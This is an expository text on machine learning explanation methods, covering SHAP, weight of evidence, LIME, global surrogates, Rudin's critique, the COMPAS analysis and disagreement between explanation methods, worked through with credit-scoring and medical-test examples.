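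The network forecast price changes only modestly well, but its results are more believable than KASPER's. Its $R^2$ on the test data ranged from 0.03 to 0.12 across the ten stocks, and it beat the linear model on nine of them. It left most of the variation in price changes unexplained, so even a correct account of the network would cover only a small part of why prices change from one trade to the next.

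### From forecasts to profits

A feature can drive a model's decisions without making them profitable. Liang, Zohren and Cucuringu (2026) study this in *From Economic Explanation to Performance Improvement in Machine-Learning Portfolios*. They traded US-style statistical arbitrage portfolios, which profit when stocks return to their usual relationships, using boosted trees and a neural network on daily data from 2006 to 2024.

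The method starts from SHAP attributions for the portfolio weights (how much of each stock to hold). It then traces each feature's effect through the trades needed to reach those weights, the returns, the volatility and the trading costs to the Sharpe ratio after costs. Some short-term signals had little effect on the weights but caused a lot of trading, particularly in certain periods of market stress. Such a signal can improve returns before costs but reduce them after costs, which a bar chart of attributions for the weights would not show.

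Liang and colleagues also tested whether each feature's attribution for the Sharpe ratio in each year differed significantly from zero at the 5% level. About 10% did. If no feature had any real effect, about 5% would still pass by chance, so chance could account for up to half of these results. An analyst who compares attributions from a calm year and a crisis year should expect many of the differences to be noise.

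Still, the attributions contained useful information. Liang and colleagues used attributions from earlier years to increase the model's exposure to features that had helped and reduce its exposure to those that had hurt, without retraining it. The neural network's Sharpe ratio after costs rose from 0.58 to 0.68 when they used the previous year's attributions, and to 0.83 when they smoothed the attributions over time. Most of the second improvement came from trading less, with average daily turnover falling from 26.7% to 13.0%. For the boosted trees, smoothing the attributions and averaging them across both models raised the ratio from 0.62 to 0.76.

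The neural network did better with the smoothed attributions than with the most recent year's. This matters for claims about regimes because it suggests that much of the change in attributions from one year to the next was temporary or random. If each year's attributions had captured conditions that persisted into the next, the most recent year should have been a good guide.

### Reconstructing one trade

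An investor choosing between funds may have no access to their models, but can ask a manager to reconstruct one past trade. The manager retrieves the inputs and model version used for that trade and checks that they reproduce the recorded forecast. The manager then changes one input at a time and reruns the model.

Suppose a fund that uses the toy model sold a stock short on the stressed day, betting that its price would fall.

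| Run | Momentum | Regime | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As recorded | 2 | Stressed | −1 |
| Average momentum | 0 | Stressed | 0 |
| Higher momentum | 3 | Stressed | −1.5 |
| Calm market | 2 | Calm | +2 |

The fund sold because the stock's momentum was high in a stressed market. The reruns show that the model would have forecast no fall with average momentum and a larger fall with higher momentum. With only the attributions of +0.35 and −1.35, the manager might wrongly explain that the fund sold because the market was stressed, despite the stock's good momentum.

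The manager should also be able to show how the forecast became an order. RegimeFolio, for example, holds no more than 15% of its portfolio in any one stock, and a limit like this may determine the size of a trade regardless of the forecast. Reconstructing the decision would also expose a regime label that depends on later events, like the one in Kim and Park's case study, because it would not be among the inputs available on the day.

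A single reconstructed trade doesn't show how the model behaves on other days or whether its forecasts are good. The investor can learn more by choosing the trades, rather than letting the manager pick them, and by including losing trades and trades from both calm and stressed markets.

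## Does the size of an attribution measure the strength of evidence?

The credit applicant's attributions, +6 for the debt ratio and −2 for income, are measured in score points. They therefore don't show that the debt ratio is three times as strong as evidence for repayment as the income is for default. To measure evidence, we need a hypothesis, a rival hypothesis, and some idea of how probable the observation is under each.

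### Weight of evidence

The standard measure goes back to wartime codebreaking, where Alan Turing used it against German naval ciphers. I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence* (1985), who worked with Turing, defines the weight of evidence that an observation $E$ provides for a hypothesis $H$ as

$$W(H : E) = \log \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

Suppose a blood test is positive for 80% of people who have a disease and 20% of people who don't. A positive result is four times as probable under the hypothesis of disease, so its weight is log 4 = 1.39, using natural logarithms. A negative result has a weight of log ¼ = −1.39. By Bayes' rule, the weight is exactly what the observation adds to the log-odds:

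$$\underbrace{\log \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)}}_{\text{posterior log-odds}} = \underbrace{\log \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}}_{\text{prior log-odds}} + W(H : E)$$

Turing used base-10 logarithms and called the unit a ban. A factor of 4 is about 6 decibans, and Good estimates that one deciban is about the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive.

Good also explains why a change in probability is a poor measure of support. A rise from 50% to 75% and a rise from 75% to 100% are both 25 percentage points, but the first requires only evidence that triples the odds, while the second requires conclusive proof.

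For several observations, Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, gives the chain rule

$$W(H : E_1 \text{ and } E_2) = W(H : E_1) + W(H : E_2 \mid E_1)$$

The last term is the weight of the second observation once we know the first. If the observations are independent under each hypothesis, knowing the first doesn't change the weight of the second, so the separate weights add up. One of Good's examples is a loaded die that lands on six a third of the time. Each six has a weight of log 2 = 0.69 in favour of the die being loaded, and each other result has a weight of −0.22, so four sixes in ten throws come to about 1.43. But if someone reports the same throw twice, the second report has a weight of zero.

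### When an attribution equals a weight of evidence

A naive Bayes classifier works in just this way. It starts from the prior log-odds and adds one weight per feature, on the assumption that the features are independent within each class. Lemaire and Clérot (2026), in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values*, study a version that multiplies each weight by a coefficient $w_i$. When the output is in log-odds, the marginal SHAP attribution of feature $i$ is

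$$\phi_i = w_i\left(\log\frac{P(x_i \mid H)}{P(x_i \mid \text{not } H)} - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(X_i \mid H)}{P(X_i \mid \text{not } H)}\right]\right)$$

So the attribution equals the weight of evidence if the coefficient is 1 and the weights in the background average zero. With the blood test, the weights average zero when half of the background patients have the disease, because positive and negative results are then equally common and their weights cancel. A positive test then gets an attribution of 1.39.

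If only 1% of patients have the disease, about 79% of all patients test negative and the average weight is −0.82. A positive test now gets an attribution of about 2.2 and a negative one gets −0.57, although neither result has become stronger or weaker evidence. The waterfall plot would start at average log-odds of −5.41, which correspond to a probability of 0.4%, while the true prior is 1%. If the background patients had much stronger evidence of disease, a feature that favours the disease could get a negative attribution.

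The background average cancels when we compare two patients. In both populations, the attributions of a positive and a negative test differ by 2.77, as do their weights. So for this kind of model, attributions of the same feature can rank patients by strength of evidence even when an attribution of zero doesn't correspond to zero evidence.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) prove in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that Shapley values can correctly divide the total weight of evidence among features, even when the model has interactions and the features are correlated. This holds if the model's probabilities are true, absent features take their conditional distribution, and the calculation averages probabilities before converting them to log-odds. Each feature's Shapley value is then its weight of evidence averaged over all orders of revealing the features. If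 the features are independent within each class, the order doesn't matter, and the average equals the feature's own weight.

The usual calculation fails the third condition because it averages log-odds rather than probabilities. Suppose the known features leave two equally likely cases, with log-odds of 0 and 4. Their probabilities are 50% and 98%, which average 74%, or log-odds of 1.05. Averaging the log-odds gives 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

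### Duplicated signals

Suppose a patient's record shows the same positive test twice because two departments copied it from one laboratory report. Either entry alone has a weight of 1.39 and raises the probability of disease from 50% to 80%. The second entry adds nothing once we know the first, so the two together also have a weight of 1.39.

The conditional Shapley value gives an entry 1.39 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its average is 0.69. With $k$ copies, each gets (log 4)/$k$, so ten copies get 0.14 each. Someone who sees ten short bars might conclude that the test hardly matters, even though it is the only evidence.

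With marginal absence, the division depends on how the model uses the copies. Suppose a positive entry is coded as +1 and a negative one as −1, and the model's log-odds are $a$ times the first entry plus $b$ times the second. The entries never differ in the data, so any coefficients that add up to 1.39 give the same predictions for every patient. The attributions of the two positive entries are $a$ and $b$.

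| Model | Predicted probability | Attribution of first entry | Attribution of second entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uses only the first | 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| Uses both equally | 80% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Overuses the first and subtracts the second | 80% | 2.77 | −1.39 |

The data can't distinguish these models. In the third, a positive test gets a negative attribution even though it is evidence of disease. The attribution correctly describes how the model uses that entry, but not what the entry indicates about the patient.

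As with interactions, Shapley values can divide the evidence correctly and still fail to show how the signals combine. In each row of the next table, two signals have a combined weight of 1.39.

| Signals | First alone | Second, given the first | Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact copies | 1.39 | 0 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Independent within each class | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| Informative only in combination | 0 | 1.39 | 0.69, 0.69 |

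In the third row, the disease is likely when exactly one of the two signals is positive, so neither is informative without the other. A doctor who has the first result and is deciding whether to order the second test needs the middle column of weights, because the Shapley values would be the same whether the second test was useless or decisive.

Sudjianto and Burakov measured how much this matters in credit data. They simulated records with six groups of features, such as missed payments and the use of revolving credit like credit cards, from a formula that let them compute the true weights. A group's score was its average weight among defaulters minus its average among everyone else. The six groups' separate scores added up to 4.56, but the whole record scored only 2.51, because several groups reflected the same financial stress. When each group counted only for what it added to the other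 five, the total was 1.43. In real data on home-equity credit lines, the corresponding estimates were 1.83, 1.32 and 1.02.

Low use of revolving credit is an example of this overlap for individual applicants. Using less than 20% of available credit had an average weight of −1.71 on its own, which is substantial evidence against default. Given the rest of the record, its average weight was only −0.49 for people with established credit files and −0.12 for those with files younger than about four years.

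They also removed instalment debt from the formula that determined default, while leaving it correlated with the other features. Once the rest of the record was known, the debt's weight was exactly zero. But among the applicants their model would decline, the debt's average Shapley share of the evidence fell only from 0.129 to 0.116. Nearly all of that share had come from the debt's association with other predictors of default, which the lender could already see.

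### Log-odds and probabilities

Many explanations use probability units because percentage points are easier to understand than log-odds. In these units, the same positive blood test looks like strong or weak evidence depending on how probable the disease was before the test.

| Prior probability | After a positive test | Change in probability | Change in log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3.9% | 2.9 points | 1.39 |
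| 50% | 80% | 30 points | 1.39 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 7.3 points | 1.39 |

At a prior of 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, so the probability becomes 4/103. At even odds, the same fourfold increase in the odds raises the probability by about ten times as many percentage points. A hospital that compared attributions between a screening programme and a specialist clinic could wrongly conclude that the test was much less informative in the programme.

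Probability units can also make independent evidence look like an interaction. If the patient with a 1% prior has a second, independent positive test of the same strength, the probability rises to 3.9% after the first test and 13.9% after the second. Each test adds 2.9 points if it comes first and 10 points if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, about 6.5 points. The interaction formula gives about 7 points. In log-odds, each test adds 1.39 in either position, and the interaction is zero.

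Log-odds can also make a change look more important to a decision than it is. A doctor may reasonably treat a patient whose risk is 80% and only monitor one whose risk is 3.9%. Good distinguishes the weight of evidence, which depends only on probabilities, from the right action, which also depends on harms and benefits.

### Explanations built on weight of evidence

An explanation can use weights of evidence directly instead of inferring them from Shapley values. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019), Alvarez-Melis, Vaughan and colleagues proposed a method that shows the prior log-odds separately from the evidence. People often neglect base rates, and an explanation that gives only the final probability doesn't separate them from the evidence.

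The method puts related features into groups and uses the chain rule to calculate a weight for each group given the previous ones. In one example, a naive Bayes classifier judged whether breast tissue was malignant from 30 measurements in ten groups. It predicted malignancy because the cells' concavity and compactness counted strongly in favour, outweighing the prior log-odds and the cells' radius and area, which counted slightly against. Grouping also helps with duplicates, because a group containing both copies of the blood test gets the full 1.39, which doesn't have to be divided between them. If the copies are in separate groups, whichever comes first gets all of it.

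When there are many classes, comparing one disease with all the others is too broad to be useful. Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, therefore developed the idea of ruling out classes in steps. An explanation of a flu diagnosis might first compare viral with bacterial diseases, and then flu with the other viral diseases. Each step has its own prior log-odds and weights. If there is no natural hierarchy, an algorithm chooses which set of classes to keep. It favours sets with strong evidence for them and penalises splits far from half and half. This takes roughly $\log_2 k$ steps for $k$ classes.

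The calculation needs the probability of the features given the class, which most classifiers don't provide. For these classifiers, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues estimate it with a second model, fitted to the classifier's predictions rather than the true labels. The resulting weights therefore describe what the classifier treats as evidence. For the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", the word would count as strong evidence of atheism. When there are too many features to model jointly, the researchers use the naive Bayes assumption, which would give every copy of a duplicated signal its full weight.

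Ten machine learning practitioners tried the method, using it to explain a random forest that sorted news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior class probabilities in the tutorial, and most ignored them or used them incorrectly. Participants could still answer questions in which the priors mattered, perhaps because the tool displayed the resulting probabilities. Seven correctly used the step-by-step explanations to say why the model had ruled out certain categories. Some participants confused a negative weight with a negative feature value, and two gave wrong answers as a result.

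The study is too small to support statistical conclusions, and none of its participants did the same tasks with SHAP or LIME. It suggests that practitioners can use weights of evidence after some training, but it doesn't show that the weights help them understand a model better, or that a patient or loan applicant could use them.

### Evidence according to the model and evidence in the world

A model's likelihoods can be wrong. If a naive Bayes classifier receives both copies of the positive blood test, it adds 1.39 twice and outputs log-odds of 2.77, or a probability of 94%, although the correct probability is still 80%.

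Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, explain how to detect this kind of error. Treat the model's log-likelihood ratio as an observation in its own right, and count how often each value occurs under the two hypotheses. The ratio is calibrated if, for every value $l$,

$$\log \frac{P(\text{the model reports } l \mid H)}{P(\text{the model reports } l \mid \text{not } H)} = l$$

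The naive Bayes classifier fails this test. It outputs 2.77 for 80% of people with the disease and 20% of people without it, so an output of 2.77 has a true weight of only 1.39. Halving the output would calibrate it, and so would giving each entry a coefficient of ½ in the weighted version.

Calibration makes the total of the attributions reliable, but not necessarily each attribution. The model with coefficients of 2.77 and −1.39 is perfectly calibrated, but it assigns a negative number to a positive test. A calibrated model can also miss most of the available evidence. If half of all patients are ill, a model that ignores the test and predicts a 50% chance of illness for everyone is calibrated, but its attribution for the test is always zero.

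Calibrated evidence can also support the wrong conclusion. Turing discovered that if weights of evidence follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ when the hypothesis is true, their variance must be $2\mu$. Noé and colleagues prove the same for calibrated log-likelihood ratios and extend it to more than two hypotheses. If the mean is 1.39, about 20% of patients who have the disease would have evidence against it. So a large attribution that supports the wrong conclusion doesn't by itself show that the model or the explanation was faulty.

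A model that is well calibrated on average can still be wrong about individuals. After recalibration, Sudjianto and Burakov's main credit model was very well calibrated over its simulated test cases, but its log-odds for an individual typically differed from the true value by 0.20 to 0.23. Among declined applicants, the typical error was 0.23 to 0.30. Sudjianto and Burakov's best estimates of the weight each feature group added had errors of 0.09 to 0.18. These estimates had the right sign for nearly all applicants when missed payments or revolving credit had a weight above 0.25 in either direction. For instalment debt, whose weights were mostly below 0.1, the errors were about as large as the weights.

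How strongly a feature counts as evidence about repayment also depends on the population considered. Lenders usually see repayment only for people they accepted. In the same simulation, an earlier lending policy had screened out many applicants who used a lot of their available credit. High use was therefore rarer among accepted borrowers than among all applicants with otherwise similar records, which made it look like stronger evidence of risk. For people the current model would decline, the weight of revolving credit differed by 0.54 on average between the two populations, and the weight of missed payments differed by 0.74.

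The naive Bayes classifier with the duplicated test shows how much the meanings of a feature's "strength" can differ. With even prior odds, the marginal SHAP attribution of the second entry is 1.39.

| Quantity for the second entry | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Influence: change in the model's log-odds when the entry goes from negative to positive | 2.77 |
| Evidence according to the model, given the first entry | 1.39 |
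| Evidence in the world, given the first entry | 0 |
| Sampling error of the attribution | 0 |

Here the attribution happens to match the evidence according to the model. It is half the size of the influence because it compares the patient with an average patient, not with one who tested negative. It also does not show that the entry is worthless to a doctor who has read the first one. The sampling error is zero because the formula gives the attribution exactly, but this does not show whether the attribution equals any of the other three quantities.

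### Uncertainty about the attribution itself

Software estimates most attributions from samples, so they aren't exact. *φ-Table*'s review of earlier work lists several sources of variation: random perturbations, background cases, auxiliary models, the choice of cases to explain, and the fitted model.

These sources need different checks. If software samples feature orders at random, running it for longer reduces the error. That wouldn't help with the duplicated test, because the attributions for each of the equally good models are already exact. Retraining might still change the first entry's attribution from 1.39 to 0.69 or 2.77, and only refitting the model reveals this variation. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) proposes intervals that separate robust from fragile claims of importance for a single prediction, and compares them with the variation across models retrained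 on resampled data.

Other work deals with different targets. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals* (2026) calculates intervals for whole types of input, such as all the images or all the text, and their width varies from case to case. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) considers the average absolute SHAP value over a population, which the standard bar chart estimates from a sample. It notes that this quantity is popular but had no established method for calculating a confidence interval. The paper is mainly about the process that generated the data, so even a narrow interval of this kind wouldn't necessarily describe a particular lender's model.

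Conti, Daka and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alignment and Stability of Feature Importance Explanations via Weight of Evidence*, apply weight of evidence to the explanations themselves. They run LIME or SHAP many times on the same case and record which features come out as most important each time. They then choose a claim, such as "sex and passenger class are the relevant features", and calculate

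$$W = \log\frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p} - \log\frac{p_0}{1 - p_0}$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of runs that select exactly those features and $p_0$ is a prior probability. The default prior is $2^{-r}$ for a claim about $r$ features, or ¼ for two. If 45 of 50 runs select the two features, the weight is log 9 + log 3 = 3.30. With 49 runs it is 4.99, and with all 50 it is infinite.

The claim can come from outside knowledge or from the method's own average attributions over the runs. In the second case, Conti and colleagues prove that the measure goes to infinity as the variation between runs vanishes. As the variation shrinks, every run eventually selects the same features as the average, so $\hat p$ approaches 1 while the prior stays fixed. Their proof assumes that the attributions vary independently and sum to 1, which is impossible unless they don't vary at all, but the result holds without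 independence.

The measure therefore indicates stability reasonably well but truth poorly. In the two-feature model, SHAP gives 0 to the feature that determines the output and 0.25 to the one whose change has no effect, and an exact calculation returns these numbers every time. After 50 runs, the weight of evidence for "feature 2 is the relevant one" would be infinite. By Good's chain rule, runs 2 to 50 should add nothing, because a deterministic calculation repeats its first answer whether or not that answer is right.

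The experiments show the same tendency. When compared with its own average, SHAP scored infinity for all 50 cases in a diabetes dataset and all 50 in a dataset on customers who cancel a service. LIME, which relies more on random sampling, scored infinity for only five cases in each. SHAP was therefore more repeatable, but these results don't show which method was more faithful to the model.

The test is more informative with an outside reference. For a random forest trained on the *Titanic* data, Conti and colleagues tested whether sex and passenger class were the two most important features for each of 50 passengers. All 50 LIME results supported the claim to some degree. With SHAP, the measure was plus infinity for 23 passengers and minus infinity for the other 27, because SHAP nearly always selected the same features for a given passenger. Conti and colleagues interpret such cases as a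 sign that features like age matter more for some passengers, but the measure can't show whether SHAP or LIME is right about those passengers.

In another experiment, they built a dataset in which three features determined the class and seven others were mixtures of those three with added noise. When the noise was low, the features LIME selected matched the random forest's own importance ranking much better than they matched the three true features. The forest had learned to rely on the mixtures, so LIME could describe the model fairly well while misrepresenting what determined the class.

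## Can a simpler surrogate model stand in for the original?

A surrogate approximates a complex model in a form that people can read, such as a short list of weights or a small decision tree. It can be local, like LIME's linear fit, which approximates the original around one case, or global, covering a whole population. Even a surrogate that approximates the original well may not be a safe substitute for it.

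### How LIME builds its fit

LIME fits a linear model to the original model's outputs on altered copies of one case, such as a message of ten different words that a classifier has labelled.

1. For each copy, LIME picks at random how many words to keep, and then which ones.
2. It gives each copy the weight $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original message and $\sigma$ is the width of the neighbourhood.
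3. It picks at most $K$ words and fits the linear model to them by weighted least squares.

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use cosine distance, which in this example is 1 minus the square root of the share of words kept. The width strongly affects which copies matter.

| Words kept | Weight if σ = 0.25 | Weight if σ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 of 10 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| 1 of 10 | 0.0006 | 0.63 |

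With the wider setting, a copy missing nine of its ten words still counts more than half as much as a copy missing one.

LIME picks the $K$ words in the last step using the lasso, a regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. This keeps the explanation short but can remove real effects. For the credit applicant, the four altered copies score −2, −4, 4 and 2. If $K$ is 1 and the copies count equally, LIME keeps the debt ratio with a coefficient of 6 and drops income. The surrogate then scores the applicant at 3, while the lender's score is 2.

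Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. A list of present and absent parts may be unable to express what the model does. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photos as "retro", keeping or removing image patches will not reveal this. The model may also be so nonlinear near the case that no linear fit is faithful. They suggest measuring how well the fit matches the model on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

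### Sampling and the width of the neighbourhood

LIME chooses its copies at random, so two runs on the same case can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the method as fairly robust to this noise because it gives little weight to copies that are unlike the original case.

An example shows when that is true, and why the width is a harder problem. Suppose Lender E gives an applicant $8 - 2u + 4u^3$ points for income, where $u$ is the difference between the applicant's income and 4. The applicant's income is 4, so a small raise would lower the score. If LIME spreads its altered incomes evenly and fits a line to the raw values, the coefficient is the average slope of the curve under the weights. The slope at $u$ is $-2 + 12u^2$, and the weighted average of $u^2$ is $\sigma^2/2$, so

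$$\text{LIME's coefficient} = -2 + 6\sigma^2$$

| Width of the neighbourhood | Coefficient of income |
| --- | --- |
| $1,000 (σ = 0.1) | −1.94 |
| $5,000 (σ = 0.5) | −0.5 |
| $10,000 (σ = 1) | +4 |

All three coefficients are correct for their own neighbourhoods, yet the last has the opposite sign to the first two. Matching the width to the change the applicant is considering doesn't fully solve the problem, because a raise of $10,000 would add 2 points, not 4.

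The noise is easier to reduce. With 100 copies drawn in proportion to the weights, the typical error in the coefficient is about 0.3 at the $5,000 width, so an occasional run would give income a positive coefficient. With 5,000 copies, the error falls to about 0.05. At the $1,000 width, the error is about 0.01 even with 100 copies, which supports what Ribeiro and colleagues say about robustness, at least for a smooth curve. A tree ensemble's output changes in steps, and a narrow neighbourhood may contain no step, in which case every coefficient is zero.

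The number of copies needed varies with the data. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) increased the number until LIME's attributions stopped changing noticeably, and settled on 3,000 copies for tables, 500 for news text and 100 for photographs. Using too few copies can give unstable results. In the experiments by Conti and colleagues, LIME's top features varied between runs for most cases.

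### Global surrogates and fidelity

To build a global surrogate, an analyst runs the original model on many cases, sets aside what actually happened in those cases, and trains a small tree or linear model to predict the original's outputs. The usual measure of success is fidelity, the share of cases on which the surrogate $g$ and the original $f$ give the same decision:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

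For models that return scores, analysts often use $R^2$ instead. Both measures compare only outputs, so a surrogate with high fidelity may still compute those outputs differently from the original model.

Suppose a lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment and accepts everyone else. An analyst without payment records notices that most refused applicants are tenants, and proposes a surrogate that refuses tenants.

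| Missed a payment | Tenant | Applicants | Lender | Surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 45 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Yes | No | 5 | Refuses | Accepts |
| No | Yes | 5 | Accepts | Refuses |
| No | No | 45 | Accepts | Accepts |

The surrogate's fidelity is 90%, but it gives the wrong reason for all 100 applicants. The original model would still refuse a tenant who bought a house to get a loan. If we tested both models on artificial applicants, with all four combinations equally common, they would agree on only 50% of them.

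If LIME could run the lender's model, it would avoid this error and give tenancy a coefficient of zero, because its altered copies change one feature without the other. A global surrogate with access to the payment records would also find the right rule and match the lender's decisions perfectly. The risk of this error is greatest when an outsider studies a secret model without knowing all its inputs.

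### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, objects to relying on surrogates when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that an explanation can't be completely faithful to the original model, because it would then equal the original and nobody would need the original. If the explanation agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong the other 10%. People who can't tell whether theirs is one of the wrong explanations can't trust the explanation or the model behind it.

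The first step is too strong as a general claim about explanations. "A small raise would lower your score" can be exactly true of Lender E without describing the rest of the model. The 10% is also less mysterious than it sounds, because anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree on a particular applicant.

Rudin's second argument, which is harder to answer, is that a surrogate can match the original's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different features. Comparing outputs won't expose this. Rudin would rather call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" than explanations. "Summary" fits the lending example well, because tenancy summarises whom the lender refuses but has no part in the decision.

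### Does COMPAS use race?

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial score with a secret formula. US courts use it to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a logistic regression to the scores of 6,172 defendants, which it had obtained from Broward County, Florida. The regression predicted whether a defendant's score was medium or high rather than low, using race, age, sex, number of earlier offences, seriousness of the charge and whether the person went on to reoffend.

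The coefficient for being Black was 0.477, which multiplies the odds of a higher score by 1.6. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, other things being equal. That figure matches the regression's reference case, a man aged 25 to 45 with no earlier offences, a felony charge and no later offence. His chance of a higher score is about 18% if he is white and 26% if he is Black.

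This regression is a surrogate for COMPAS. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that the regression doesn't show that COMPAS uses race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so if the surrogate gets the effect of age wrong, its race term can make up for the error.

Rudin and colleagues tried to recover the effect of age directly. They assumed that COMPAS adds up separate contributions, in which case people with no criminal history should have the lowest scores for their age, and the lower edge of a plot of score against age should trace the effect of age. That edge was a bent line, falling by 0.056 a year up to the age of 33, 0.032 a year up to 50 and 0.021 a year after that, although the COMPAS guide for practitioners describes a straight line. They subtracted this curve from the scores and trained four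 kinds of model to predict what was left, with and without race as an input. For the general score, the typical error of the best model was 0.506 with race and 0.520 without. They therefore hypothesise that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account.

ProPublica's published regression puts age into three bands, though Rudin and colleagues wrongly criticize it for using a linear term. The bands are still crude. On Rudin and colleagues' curve, the contribution of age falls by 0.8 between the ages of 25 and 45, all within the middle band, so race could still have absorbed some of the effect of age.

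Rudin and colleagues' hypothesis has a similar weakness. A surrogate's inputs don't prove which inputs COMPAS uses, so an equally good surrogate without race doesn't prove that COMPAS ignores race. Adding race reduced the error slightly in all eight of their comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.014. They also lacked data on many of the questionnaire's items, and some of these, such as how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, may be related to race. They say that only the designers of COMPAS could verify the hypothesis.

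The company's reply settled part of the dispute about age, but not the question about race. In *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote the company as saying that the formula in the guide was an informal description and that the guide wasn't meant to discuss transformations of the variables. They take this to mean that the model may indeed use a nonlinear function of age.

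ProPublica also found, without using a surrogate, that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, 45% of Black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. This finding is a count of COMPAS's outputs, so it holds whichever features produced them. Researchers dispute whether it shows bias. A group of criminologists concluded in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had failed to show that COMPAS is racially biased, and Rudin and colleagues found that a simple model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by this measure.

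### Surrogates as idealisations

A defender of surrogates can reply that all useful models leave things out. Engineers treat surfaces as frictionless in their calculations, and the results are good enough as long as they know when friction matters. On this view, a surrogate is an idealisation and should be judged by whether it is accurate enough for a stated purpose within a stated range.

Lender B's rule for income is exactly a straight line with a slope of −2 between incomes of 3.5 and 4.5. A surrogate with this slope does not describe the whole model correctly, but if the lender publishes the range along with it, an applicant with an income of 4 can rely on it for any raise up to $5,000. The tenancy surrogate would be useless for advising applicants, but it would work for forecasting how many of next month's applicants the lender will refuse, provided that the mix of applicants stays the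 same.

This reply answers Rudin's first argument better than the second. A surrogate that matches the model on ordinary cases can support claims about the model's ordinary outputs, but claims about what happens when someone changes a feature need evidence from cases where that feature has changed. The idealisation also needs a stated range and error, which a bare list of LIME coefficients lacks. Developers can also deliberately produce surrogate explanations that misrepresent a model, so readers need some reason to trust whoever produced them.

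Rudin would avoid the need for a surrogate by using an interpretable model in the first place, which raises the question of whether that model would be less accurate. She reports that COMPAS predicts reoffending no better than a list of three rules based on age, sex and number of earlier offences. In a project on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms she compared on a fixed dataset differed in performance by at most 1%. She accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, though she thinks some interpretability is possible there too.

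Simple models sometimes lose accuracy on tabular data too. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared several kinds of model on 24 tabular datasets. Logistic regression, a linear model for log-odds, averaged 79.2% accuracy, while XGBoost, a popular tree ensemble, averaged 82.7%. All the models used default settings, so the gap might shrink with tuning or with a different interpretable model. Still, a difference of 3.5 percentage points might matter to a lender with a million applicants.

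### Different methods, same prediction

Someone who doubts a surrogate explanation such as LIME may check it by running SHAP or Integrated Gradients on the same prediction. To study what happens then, Krishna and colleagues first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. By disagreement they meant that the methods gave different top features, a different order or opposite signs. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable.

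Krishna and colleagues compared six methods (LIME, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, and the gradient multiplied by the input) on four datasets of criminal records, credit applications, news and photographs. For a neural network trained to reproduce COMPAS risk labels from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave negatively correlated feature rankings for multiple defendants. On news text, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Random noise can't explain much of this disagreement, because the researchers had checked that more samples would hardly change the results.

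On tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. The gradient and Integrated Gradients measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. In the credit score example, they have opposite signs for both of our applicant's features.

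The size of the parts being scored also affects how closely methods agree. On photographs, LIME and SHAP both scored large patches, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their scores had a correlation of 0.001.

Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices that users rarely see:

- what it means for a feature to be absent;
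- which baseline to use;
- which path to follow from the baseline to the input;
- how to make the altered copies;
- how to pass credit back through the layers of a network, for methods that do this.

They think the question of which of two explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. That is fair when nobody has said what the explanation is for. But if the applicant asks whether a small raise would help, that question has a right answer, and a method can get it wrong.

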